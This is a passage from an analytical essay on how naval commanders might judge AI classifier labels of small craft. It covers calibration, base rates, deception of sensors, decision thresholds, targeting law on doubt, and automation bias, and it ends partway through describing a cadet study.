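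In the worst recent case of a correct position with a wrong identity, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people. The strike came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran. According to preliminary findings that Air Force Times cites from CNN, US Central Command had produced the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. Former officials blamed stale data that people had supplied, and did not blame AI. The missile seems to have hit the point it was aimed at, but the record of what stood there was years old and wrong. A track's identity can also go out of date while its position is refreshed every few seconds, so the identity needs its own date.

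### How engineers measure calibration

In its last step, a classifier usually takes the raw number it has produced for each possible class and uses a function called softmax to turn these into positive numbers that add up to 100%. The largest is the confidence score. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that this score looks like a probability but is not necessarily one, and that networks are often overconfident.

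Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. To measure it, engineers take labels they can check against known answers, group them by confidence score, and count how many in each group were right. For example, a navy could do this with 1,000 of the scout's labels.

| Score | Labels | Average score | Correct labels | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 50 | 50% | 5 points |
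| 60–80% | 200 | 70% | 120 | 60% | 10 points |
| 80–90% | 300 | 85% | 210 | 70% | 15 points |
| 90–100% | 400 | 95% | 320 | 80% | 15 points |

This classifier is overconfident, especially at its highest scores. When its score is 95%, it is wrong one time in five. Overconfidence is usually summarized by the expected calibration error, the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of labels at each score. Here it is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.4 × 15 = 13 points, or 0.13 on the scale researchers normally use.

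A common fix is temperature scaling, in which engineers divide all the raw numbers by one constant before the softmax step. They choose the constant using a separate set of labelled examples. A constant above one lowers the confidence scores but keeps the classes in the same order, so the classifier makes as many mistakes as before.

A small calibration error can make a system look better than it is. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) measured the calibration error of detectors that use ordinary and infrared cameras to find small drones. The error was 0.082 for infrared alone and 0.055 to 0.057 for the methods that combined both cameras. These errors are low, but most of the frames contained a drone. According to the study, a detector that is confidently right most of the time on such data will look well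 calibrated because of how the data is made up. Attack craft are rare at sea, so a navy would need separate figures for armed craft.

Calibration also depends on what counts as a correct detection. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied the detection of people in infrared drone images, where a person fills less than 0.1% of the picture. A standard training method for improving calibration counts a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true box by at least half. For a person 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a box two pixels off sideways and one pixel off vertically overlaps by only 30%, so the method treats a good detection as an error and lowers its score. In the images where people stood out least from the background, this raised the calibration error from 0.069 to 0.076. Judging boxes by their distance from the true box instead gave a lower error than the overlap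 rule. A distant boat is also only a few pixels across, so the score beside its label may partly reflect how closely its box fits.

### Objects and weather missing from the training data

Softmax gives each class the network was trained on a score, and the scores must add up to 100%. If the scout's classifier was trained only on trawlers, yachts and attack craft, it cannot label a pilot boat "none of these". It gives the pilot boat whichever label fits best, sometimes with a high score.

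Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, measured how badly networks can classify ships in satellite radar images from a collection they weren't trained on. They tested six pretrained networks on cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels, using two public collections of images from different satellites. When they trained a network called Prithvi on one collection and tested it on the other, it classified 64.5% of the ships correctly, mostly because it labelled nearly every ship a cargo ship and about 64% of them were. It recognised almost every cargo ship but no tankers or fishing vessels.

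Awais and colleagues also found that low confidence does not reliably reveal ships of a type left out of a network's training. They ran six tests, leaving out each type in each collection in turn. In three of them, even the best network's confidence did worse than chance, meaning it tended to be higher for ships of the type left out of its training. Measuring how far an image lies from the training examples worked much better in some tests, but no better than guessing for tankers in one collection.

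A change in the background can cause similar problems. Radar detectors learn to separate targets from clutter (unwanted echoes from waves, rain and land), which changes with the conditions. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a detector's average confidence tends to overstate its accuracy once the echoes no longer resemble its training data. A crew at sea can't count the detector's errors because it has no correct answers to check against. The paper instead proposes comparing the detector's outputs with the mix of targets and clutter in its training data. On measured radar data, this method estimated accuracy better than existing methods did, but it could probably mistake a real change in traffic for a failing detector.

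Recalibrating for the new conditions improves only the score. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment with street scenes in fog, in which recalibration made the scores more reliable but the detector still located objects less accurately. With well-calibrated scores, a commander at least knows to trust the labels less in fog. Much of this evidence comes from roads and satellites. Measurements of how calibration changes with sea state, for a camera a metre or two above the water, are much harder to find.

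### Maven's recognition figures

The best-known accuracy figures for military AI are for Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to find objects in drone video and grew into a widely used targeting system. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times, which repeated these figures in March 2026, also described an experimental US Air Force targeting tool from 2021 that reported 90% confidence but was about 25% accurate in real conditions. Major General Daniel Simpson, who called the tool "confidently wrong", blamed the training data.

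These numbers are out of date, and they were never very informative, because an accuracy of 60% could describe a system that misses many tanks or one that reports many tanks that are not there. A commander would use those two systems differently.

Newer information comes mainly from a book on Maven by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. Kraus's review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its earliest use, in Somalia. Another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% success rate in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground. Snow and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets caused problems in Ukraine. Long after its deployment there, Maven still produced ten false detections for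 every square kilometre it examined. Unlike the success rates, this figure separates false alarms from misses.

Manson is equally doubtful about recognition on board small unmanned craft. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she said that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the attack drones she investigated. Engineers had trained algorithms on many images of Chinese vessels, and the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer.

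The Pentagon does not seem to have released a newer accuracy figure. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, has written criteria for evaluating such models and a standard "model card" to document each one. By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one of them Maven's (MeriTalk, 2025). Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced the accreditations but did not say how accurate the models were. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and Maven's may well have too, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

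### What one flag is worth

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, Whitworth described positive identification as telling a decision-maker "my level of confidence" that a target is not a noncombatant. For the frigate's captain, that means the probability that this craft is armed, given that the classifier has flagged it. The classifier's test results instead give the probability that it flags a craft, given that the craft is armed. To calculate the first probability from the second, the captain also needs the base rate, which is how common armed craft are in the area.

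Suppose 2% of the small craft in the area are armed, and the classifier flags 90% of armed craft and 5% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 small craft, 20 are armed, and the classifier flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless craft. Only 18 of the 67 flagged craft, or about 27%, are armed.

This is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply with odds. Before the flag, the odds that the craft is armed are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag is 90 ÷ 5 = 18 times as likely from an armed craft as from a harmless one, so it multiplies the odds by 18, to 18 to 49. If a second, independent sensor with the same rates also flags the craft, the odds are multiplied by 18 again, to 324 to 49, which is a probability of about 87%.

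| Evidence | Armed craft left | Harmless craft left | Chance that the craft is armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report yet | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| One flag | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| A flag, and a second report derived from it | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Flags from two independent sensors | 16.2 | 2.45 | 87% |
| Flags from two sensors that share many false alarms | 16.2 | 24.5 | 40% |
| A flag, then no flag from an independent sensor | 1.8 | 46.55 | 4% |

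A report derived from the first flag adds no evidence about whether the craft is armed, because it arrives whenever that flag does, whether or not the flag is right. Counting both makes the stated error of a position too small, and it can raise the calculated probability that the craft is armed from 27% to 87%. A single camera can cause the same mistake if it flags the craft in three successive frames and software treats the flags as independent. The calculated probability then exceeds 99%, even if every frame shows the same net hauler.

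Real sensors are often only partly independent of each other. In the 40% row, the second sensor also flags half of the harmless craft that the first one flagged. Two classifiers trained on the same images could easily behave like this. Zang and colleagues warn that detectors with the same design and training data may make the same errors when conditions change, so their agreement makes both look better than they are. Radar measurements of how the craft moves would probably add more evidence than a second camera with the same software.

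How often a flag is right depends as much on the base rate of armed craft as on the sensor. On a test set with equal numbers of armed and harmless craft, this classifier's flags would be right 95% of the time, and a supplier could truthfully give them a score of 95%. In the frigate's waters, the same flags are right only 27% of the time because harmless boats are much more common there, even though the camera and software are working correctly. Temperature scaling on the supplier's test set would not reveal the problem.

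Manson heard an argument for accepting weaker recognition at sea that also relies on a higher base rate. It holds that once a war has started and civilian ships have had time to leave, everything in a given area could count as hostile. If half the remaining craft are armed, a craft that the classifier flags once does have a 95% chance of being armed. But the case for firing then depends mostly on the belief that the civilians have left, which no classifier has checked. The force's own vessels may also be in the area.

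The 2% is a guess based on intelligence reports and past traffic, so a careful staff would repeat the calculation with other values. The probability after one flag is about 8% if the starting value is 0.5%, and about 67% if it is 10%. The detection rate is uncertain too. If fog cut it from 90% to 30% and false alarms stayed the same, the probability after one flag would be only 11%, starting from the original 2%.

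### Deception

All of these rates come from tests in which nobody tried to fool the sensor, but an opponent looks for the cases in which it fails.

An attacker can target the classifier itself. Reifschneider added printable patterns designed to confuse the detector to images of unmanned attack boats. The patterns hid the boat in 18–29% of attempts when the attacker knew the detector's design or a closely related one, and in 5–8% when the attacker had only an unrelated design to practise on. None of the 420 configurations made a hostile boat pass as a harmless one. The test was entirely digital, with only 33 to 37 usable images per detector, so the percentages are rough. A hidden boat also still shows up on radar, and a radar track with nothing on camera is itself suspicious.

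Ordinary disguise is simpler and more dangerous. Houthi forces in Yemen have used fishing boats in confirmed attacks on shipping, and some attack boats carried dummies that made them look crewed. Radar and camera both detect such a boat, and the camera system labels it a fishing boat. Reifschneider assumed that disguise works on a classifier, without measuring how often, and asked whether movement would still expose the boat. Disguise can also deceive a human lookout, so the lookout and the camera system may both report a harmless fishing boat because of the same disguise.

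On land, camouflage mostly causes missed detections. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because "they are all still camouflaged". Decoys cause false detections. The resulting track may give the decoy's position accurately, and a second sensor may confirm it if the decoy imitates the right signal as well as the right shape.

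False positions are now common at sea. *All Eyes on the Water*, a March 2026 article in Ocean News & Technology, cites an estimate by the monitoring company GPSPatron that interference with satellite navigation affected more than 10,000 vessels in one quarter of 2025. European coastal states have reported sustained jamming and spoofing in the Baltic and North Seas and attribute much of it to governments. Jamming blocks the satellite signal, while spoofing replaces it with a false one and can pull a vessel off course gradually without triggering an alarm. The positions ships broadcast over AIS can be obviously wrong, and in 2024 they briefly showed more than a hundred ships at Beirut's airport. The article promotes a camera system as the remedy and takes its figures from others.

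A false position can also corrupt an identity. If spoofing shifts the scout's estimate of its own position by 2 km, the scout reports every boat 2 km from its true position. A trawler's accurate AIS broadcast then no longer lines up with the camera detection, and the trawler appears on the frigate's display as an unidentified craft that is not broadcasting. An attacker can also disguise an armed boat by transmitting a trawler's name from it.

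Disguise also makes the absence of a flag less reassuring. In the example above, the classifier misses 2 of the 20 armed craft, so a craft without a flag has about a 0.2% chance of being armed. If the enemy disguises its boats well enough that the classifier flags only half of them, the chance rises to about 1.1%. That is still low for any one boat, but ten armed craft would now pass as ordinary traffic instead of two.

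## How much certainty each kind of decision needs

After one flag from the scout's classifier, the approaching craft has about a 27% chance of being armed. What the frigate's captain should do depends on that chance and on how bad it would be to act against a harmless boat or to ignore an armed one.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose that acting against a harmless craft costs A, that failing to act against an armed one costs N, and that correct choices cost nothing. If the craft is armed with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, because it is a mistake only when the craft is harmless. Not acting has an expected cost of p × N. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × N is greater than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to:

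p > A ÷ (A + N)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so any unit will do. The figures below are imaginary.

| Action | Cost if the craft is harmless | Cost of not acting if it is armed | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the helicopter to look | 0.2 | 20 | 1% |
| Alter course | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Jam the craft's radio | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Fire | 100 | 20 | 83% |

At 27%, altering course has an expected loss of 0.73, compared with 5.4 for carrying on as before and 73 for firing. The report justifies altering course and looking again, but falls far short of justifying firing. It also narrowly justifies jamming, but if the loss from wrongly jamming a boat were 8 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 29% and jamming would no longer be justified.

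The formula compares each action with doing nothing, which can mislead a captain who has several options. At 87% certainty, firing has an expected loss of 13 and doing nothing has one of 17, so the formula favours firing. But altering course has an expected loss of only 0.13 if it takes the ship out of danger. On these numbers, firing is the best choice only once manoeuvring can no longer keep the ship safe.

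The assumption that correct choices carry no loss is also too generous, since a turn may not shake off a real attack craft. If turning always has a loss of 1 and removes only half the danger, its expected loss is 1 + 10p, against 20p for carrying on. The threshold for turning then doubles to 10%, still well below 27%. The assumption hardly matters for firing, where a loss of 2 for a justified shot raises the threshold from 83% to 85%.

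### How long to wait for another sensor

A second, independent sensor with the same error rates would raise the probability to 87% if it also flagged the craft, and lower it to 4% if it did not. If manoeuvre were not an option, the captain would fire at 87% and hold fire at 4%.

Of every 67 craft that the scout flags, 18 are armed and 49 are harmless. A captain who fires only after a second flag would, on average, stop 16.2 of the armed craft, let 1.8 through and fire on 2.45 harmless boats. If each armed craft let through counts as a loss of 20 and each harmless boat fired on as a loss of 100, the total loss is 1.8 × 20 + 2.45 × 100 = 281, or about 4.2 per flagged craft. Without the second sensor, the best policy is never to fire, which gives a loss of 18 × 20 = 360, or about 5.4 per flagged craft. The second report therefore reduces the loss by about 1.2 per flagged craft, provided it arrives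 in time.

Suppose the craft approaches at 40 knots and can attack from 5 km, and the helicopter needs 5 to 15 minutes to report, with every time in that range equally likely.

| Distance to the craft | Time until it can attack | Chance that the report arrives in time | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 20 minutes | 100% | 1.2 |
| 20 km | 12 minutes | 71% | 0.8 |
| 15 km | 8 minutes | 31% | 0.4 |
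| 10 km | 4 minutes | 0% | 0 |

A captain who waits until the craft is 10 km away to ask for a second look has waited too long. Turning away helps even if the frigate cannot escape. If it runs at 25 knots directly away from a craft 20 km off, the gap closes at only 15 knots, and the captain has 32 minutes instead of 12. Turning away requires only 5% certainty, so the captain can do it first and use the extra time to gather evidence for a decision that requires more.

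A report that could not change the decision has no value, however quickly it arrives. A copy of the scout's own track leaves the probability at 27%, and a second camera that shares many of the first one's false alarms raises it only to 40%. The captain would hold fire in both cases.

### Weaknesses of the calculation

The weights given to the two errors are open to argument. A captain responsible for 150 sailors might rate an attack on the frigate as far worse than the loss of a fishing boat with a crew of five. Swapping the weights of 100 and 20 lowers the threshold for firing to 17%. The calculation would then allow the captain to fire on the 27% track, even though the craft is probably harmless.

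The probabilities are also sensitive to small errors in the assumed rates. The 87% figure assumes that 2% of small craft in the area are armed. If the true share is 1%, two flags give 77%, which is too low to justify firing. If the share is 2% but both sensors flag 6% of harmless boats instead of 5%, the result is 82%, which is also too low. No navy is likely to know these rates to within a percentage point. The case for altering course depends much less on exact rates, since one flag gives about 8% even if only 0.5% of small craft are armed.

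Even if every number were right, about one in eight shots taken at 87% certainty would hit a harmless boat. Whether the captain may take that risk is a legal question that can't be settled with the formula.

### The duty to verify a target

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting civilians in war, requires anyone planning or deciding on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. After the decision, the attacker must still cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If a helicopter crew sees fishing nets on the target's deck, that report has to reach the captain who ordered the attack in time to stop the shot.

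Most of the Protocol's rules on attacks cover fighting at sea only where it may affect civilians on land. It separately requires forces operating at sea to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid losing civilian lives. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, also requires every force to distinguish military from civilian targets. The Protocol has 174 state parties, but the United States is not one of them, so two captains in an allied fleet could be looking at the same shared track under different treaty obligations. Defense One (2023), for example, describes an American destroyer and a Canadian frigate sailing through the Taiwan Strait together.

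The US Defense Department set out its own version of the duty in its 2023 revision of the Law of War Manual. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a summary in the American Journal of International Law, lists the precautions the revision recommends. Commanders can review how reliable their information is, check no-strike lists, obtain visual identification from surveillance aircraft, or summon a vessel to stop and watch how it reacts. A precaution is "feasible" if it is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

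The frigate's captain could do several of these things. With 20 minutes left, a captain who fired at 87% without requesting the scout's image or hailing the craft would probably have broken the duty to verify, even though the calculation favoured firing. With two minutes left and the radio link down, the same shot would be easier to defend. The law requires a second look whenever one is feasible, while under the calculation a second look is justified only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

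### What the law does with doubt

Verification often leaves some doubt. Under the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. An object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, counts as civilian if there is doubt about whether the enemy is using it. Neither rule specifies how much doubt is enough to prohibit an attack.

In the 1970s the drafters discussed how much doubt should prevent an attack, but did not resolve it. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) recounts that Australia proposed keeping the presumption until a person's status was "otherwise established", while Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed keeping it until there were reasonable grounds to expect a hostile act. The conference rejected both amendments. Schmitt and Schauss argue that the articles cannot mean that any doubt prevents an attack, because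 states have never fought that way.

States that accept the Protocol interpret it differently. Under the British manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt", and this does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The Canadian Armed Forces' *Chapter 5*, which sets out rules of combat, is stricter as written. It requires members who are in doubt to treat the person or object as civilian and not to attack.

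The first edition of the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, in 2015, denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. It argued that such a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to hide among civilians. The 2023 revision reversed this position after years of criticism from lawyers and members of Congress. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. To attack, they need an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective, not "mere speculation". They may attack "even if they have some doubt", as long as they act in good faith and take feasible precautions. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, stressed in Articles of War's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) that forces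 could still act "at the speed of relevance".

Some lawyers think the revision goes too far. The military lawyer Bill Boothby, writing in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of commentaries in West Point's Articles of War, agrees with two other contributors that the Protocol's rule applies only once doubt arises, while the American presumption applies from the outset. The difference could matter a great deal for AI-generated tracks. If a display shows "armed attack craft, 95%", the bridge crew may have no doubt, and the Protocol's rule would then not apply. Under the American wording, the captain must presume that the craft is protected and decide whether the label is good enough to overcome that presumption.

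The requirement of honest belief also limits what the cost calculation can justify. The captain who swapped the costs and got a threshold of 17% would be firing on a track with a 27% chance of being right. Someone who thinks a craft is nearly three times as likely to be harmless as armed probably cannot honestly believe that it is armed.

### Self-defence

Rules on self-defence start from what the craft is doing. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's standing rules of engagement, American unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. In the Washington Examiner's *Rules of engagement; or, ROE vs. Wait*, a soldier recalls a card the US Army gave to soldiers that defines a hostile act as an actual use of force and hostile intent as "the threat of imminent use of force", with no percentage of certainty for either.

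The scout's label doesn't show whether a craft intends to attack. This may not matter in wartime, when an enemy attack craft is a military objective by its nature, even in harbour, but it matters a great deal in a tense peacetime. If one in ten armed craft that approach the frigate intends to attack, a craft with an 87% chance of being armed has only about a 9% chance of attacking. To judge intent, the captain would want to know whether the craft had ignored a warning, aimed a weapon or kept turning towards the ship, but most of that information is missing from a track.

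Speed and heading are the exceptions, but they are ambiguous, because a fisherman hurrying home past a frigate also approaches it fast. According to Just Security, the Joint Chiefs last updated the standing rules in 2005, long before navies had classifiers on small unmanned boats, so the definitions were not written for this kind of evidence.

### Whether the law should set a number

Neither targeting law nor the rules on self-defence contain a numerical threshold for certainty. The 2023 manual expressly rejects any "fixed standard of evidence or proof" and makes reasonableness depend on the time available, the risk to civilians and friendly forces, and the expected military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross lists similar factors in its guidance on civilians who take part in fighting: the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a wrong decision would probably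 cause.

These factors are close to the inputs of the cost calculation, and Schmitt and Schauss make the connection almost explicit. Their test weighs the value of an attack's intended effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, against the value of unintended harm to civilians, multiplied by the probability of causing it. If the weapon is equally likely to destroy either kind of target, and destroying the right target always has the intended effect, their inequality rearranges to:

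probability of correct identification > civilian harm ÷ (civilian harm + military value)

This is the formula from the start of the section, with military value in place of the loss from not acting, though Schmitt and Schauss do not rearrange it themselves. Their version also covers strikes that might achieve little even if they hit the right target. If sinking one attack craft has only half the intended effect because others are close behind, the military value falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold rises from 83% to 91%.

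They warn against applying any of this mechanically, because nobody can measure the value of an attack and the harm from a mistaken one on a common scale. Schmitt repeated the argument in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023). He thinks a single threshold doesn't account for how more valuable targets justify accepting more uncertainty. A numerical threshold might also encourage false precision, with staff adjusting their estimates until a target passes.

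Geoffrey Corn wants more structure and proposes tiers borrowed from American law on police searches. Attacking military equipment would need only "reasonable suspicion", attacking an object normally in civilian use would need "probable cause", and attacking a civilian thought to be taking part in the fighting would need a preponderance of evidence, meaning that the civilian is more likely than not to be taking part. The standard would be higher still away from any active battlefield. Soldiers could learn these tiers, but they do not work well for the frigate, because the captain has to know whether the contact is a warship or a fishing boat before choosing a tier, and the label may be wrong about that.

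Adil Haque starts from the moral claim that killing an innocent person by mistake is worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill. He concludes that an attacker must always reasonably believe the target is a combatant, and needs considerably more certainty when little depends on the attack. In weighing the two errors, this means giving wrongful killing extra weight. Schmitt and Schauss object that this standard brings in philosophy that states never agreed to. Their objection is fair as a statement of existing law, but any weighting involves a moral judgment, including one that counts both kinds of death equally.

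Recent pressure on American practice has come from the other direction. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a group of military lawyers preparing for large-scale war who accept the law but want to read it narrowly, to avoid putting what they see as unsustainable limits on commanders. They would strongly dislike having to meet a fixed, demanding percentage of certainty.

Software weakens the case for leaving the standard entirely to judgment, because the scout's classifier already has a threshold for flagging a craft. The engineer who chose it may have been thinking about cluttered displays rather than missile fire. A single legal threshold, such as 90%, would be hard to defend for every target and battle, but a navy could write down the error rates it will accept on a particular mission before a label can contribute to a decision to fire. The captain would still make the final judgment, and the engineer's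 choice would be visible.

### Positive identification and intelligence confidence

The standard in commanders' orders is positive identification. American rules in Iraq and Afghanistan defined it as "reasonable certainty" that a proposed target was a legitimate military one. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were not allowed to release their weapons if they could not positively identify the target. Schmitt and Schauss dislike the term because "positive" suggests a fixed degree of certainty, which the law does not set.

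A policy standard for certainty, like other rules of engagement, can be stricter than the law. In 2013, American policy for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty" about the target and the same certainty that no civilians would be hurt.

Governments can loosen such a standard without changing any treaty. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed "stupid rules of engagement" in March 2026, and that Human Rights Watch warned such remarks could play down legal limits. A standard can also weaken while its wording stays the same. That July, The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon report, which found that the department's centre for protecting civilians had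 lost most of its employees and abandoned a database of records. The centre was also building an AI assistant to speed up the work.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American standard for written intelligence analysis, assigns percentage ranges to the words analysts use to express certainty. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%.

| Standard | Wording | Percentage |
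|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Civilian "in case of doubt" | None |
| British manual | Civilian in cases of "substantial doubt" | None |
| US Law of War Manual, 2023 | "Honest and genuine belief", with some doubt allowed | None |
| Positive identification, Iraq and Afghanistan | "Reasonable certainty" | None |
| US counterterrorism strikes, 2013 | "Near certainty" | None |
| Intelligence Community Directive 203 | "Very likely" | 80–95% |

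On the directive's scale, the craft is "unlikely" to be armed after one flag and "very likely" to be armed after two independent flags. Whether "very likely" amounts to "reasonable certainty" is unclear, because the two vocabularies developed separately. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) treats the role of analysts in deciding what counts as a military objective as a neglected subject in the law of war, and this mismatch shows why the subject deserves attention.

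The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence behind a judgment. To avoid confusing readers, analysts must not combine the two in one sentence. An analyst could report that the craft is very likely armed, then say in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the estimate rests on a guess about local traffic. A classifier's confidence score describes only likelihood, and not always accurately. The captain would learn more from a display that showed both, such as "87%, low confidence, no test data for this sea state".

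### Whether machine-made tracks need a higher bar

If a lookout and a classifier each report to the captain an 87% chance that the craft is armed, the cost calculation gives the same result for both, because it has no term for the source of the probability. The American manual likewise lets commanders rely on information whether they observed it themselves or obtained it "from other persons or means", which would include an unmanned scout.

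Some soldiers have argued on practical grounds for holding machines to the same standard as people. In 2019 Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led work on the US Army's future armoured vehicles, said that machines should be at least "as good as a human", and that people are less reliable than they assume. Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI* reports him telling a conference that human gunners scanning through a sight pick up only 80–85% of targets. *Trusting AI*, a US Army War College study (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023), similarly makes it a condition of trust that a system with AI performs at least as well as people alone. But Coffman's figure covers only missed targets, and a machine could match it while labelling every trawler an attack craft, so the comparison has to cover false identifications too.

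The argument for a higher standard of certainty rests on how machines fail. Pfaff and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained only on tanks in the desert, which might not recognize one partly covered in snow. An enemy who tampers with the training data could also make a classifier miss a whole type of target. A lookout, by contrast, can say what prompted a report, and a captain who knows the lookout can judge how much to discount it.

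These are good reasons to lower a stated probability of 87%. A captain who has already lowered it to 60% and also demands a higher threshold is counting the same weakness twice. Scale is a better argument for raising the threshold. A lookout's mistake usually affects one ship, whereas a dozen scouts with the same software can repeat a mistake until somebody notices. If wrongly firing on one boat made it likely that the fleet would fire on a second, the harm from the error would double to 200 and the threshold would rise to 91%.

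Speed is the main argument for requiring less certainty before acting on AI-generated tracks. Pfaff and colleagues observe that when both sides have similar tools, the side that completes the targeting cycle faster wins, which pushes people to rely on the machine even at extra risk. When a missile is a minute away, a human report may not arrive in time. Commanders need less certainty when waiting is dangerous, but this applies equally to a lookout's report, so urgency cannot justify a lower threshold for software alone.

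An unmanned scout may make a weak identification harder to excuse. A commander might reasonably refuse to send a crewed patrol boat within 200 m of a possible attack craft, but sending an unmanned boat risks only equipment. This makes a closer look feasible, and the duty to verify probably requires it.

The acceptable error rate also depends on where a force uses the machine. *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025), by former State Department lawyer Charles Trumbull, describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon that recognises 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for one. Among ten armoured vehicles and ten buses, 91% of the vehicles it attacked would be armoured. With ten armoured vehicles and 200 buses, only a third would be. Trumbull suggests using the weapon at night, when buses are empty, and keeping it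 at least 500 feet from schools. Such limits reduce both the number of mistakes and the harm each one does. A navy could similarly let a scout's labels count towards a decision to fire only outside known fishing grounds.

The same threshold should probably apply to people and machines, with more scrutiny of how a machine's probability was obtained. Boothby argues that if a force knows that certain biases cause misidentification and knows how to reduce them, doing so is part of its legal duty to take precautions. The same reasoning should apply to a classifier's known weaknesses. For the scout, a navy would need error rates measured in similar waters and reported separately for armed and harmless craft. Without them, the captain should treat even a score of 95% as a reason to look again.

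## What people do when they check machine output

A second look at the fast craft helps only if the person looking might disagree with the label. Suppose the captain asks the watch officer to confirm that the craft is armed, and the officer reads "armed attack craft" off the display and says yes. The captain has only heard the scout's report twice, so the chance that the craft is armed is still 27%. Psychologists have studied for decades how often people confirm a machine's output without checking it, and how often they ignore a machine that is right.

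### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, for instance by firing at a mislabelled trawler. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Older military research, such as *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), calls the two problems misuse and disuse.

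Trusting a system too much or too little wastes attention as well as causing errors. The University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams* points out that people who trust a system too much leave it alone for too long, while people who trust it too little supervise it at the expense of other work. An operator with a dozen unmanned vessels could easily do both, by watching one scout constantly and forgetting the rest.

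How much a person should defer to the machine depends on how accurate each is at that moment. Suppose the classifier labels 80% of craft correctly, an officer watching the helicopter's video labels 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. If "armed" and "harmless" are the only labels, the two disagree on 38% of craft. The classifier is right in 63% of those disagreements, so the officer should usually defer to it. If spray on the scout's lens then cuts the classifier's accuracy to 55%, it is right in only 34% of disagreements, and the officer should usually keep their own label.

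Telling a crew to trust the system more would improve the crew's decisions in the first case but worsen them in the second. The aim is for the crew to rely on the system as much as its reliability warrants, and to adjust that reliance when conditions change.

Most of the scout's flags are false alarms because armed craft are rare. A watch officer who has checked a string of flagged boats and found only fishing nets may be slow to react to the next flag, even though a flagged craft is still far more likely to be armed than an unflagged one.

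### West Point cadets and young civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured automation bias directly in future army officers. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested in May 2025, with 702 members of the public who had taken the same test in 2022. The public group came from nine countries, including the United States, and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university, to match the cadets.

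Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The first five were easier. In the last five, the picture could hide one of the three features completely.

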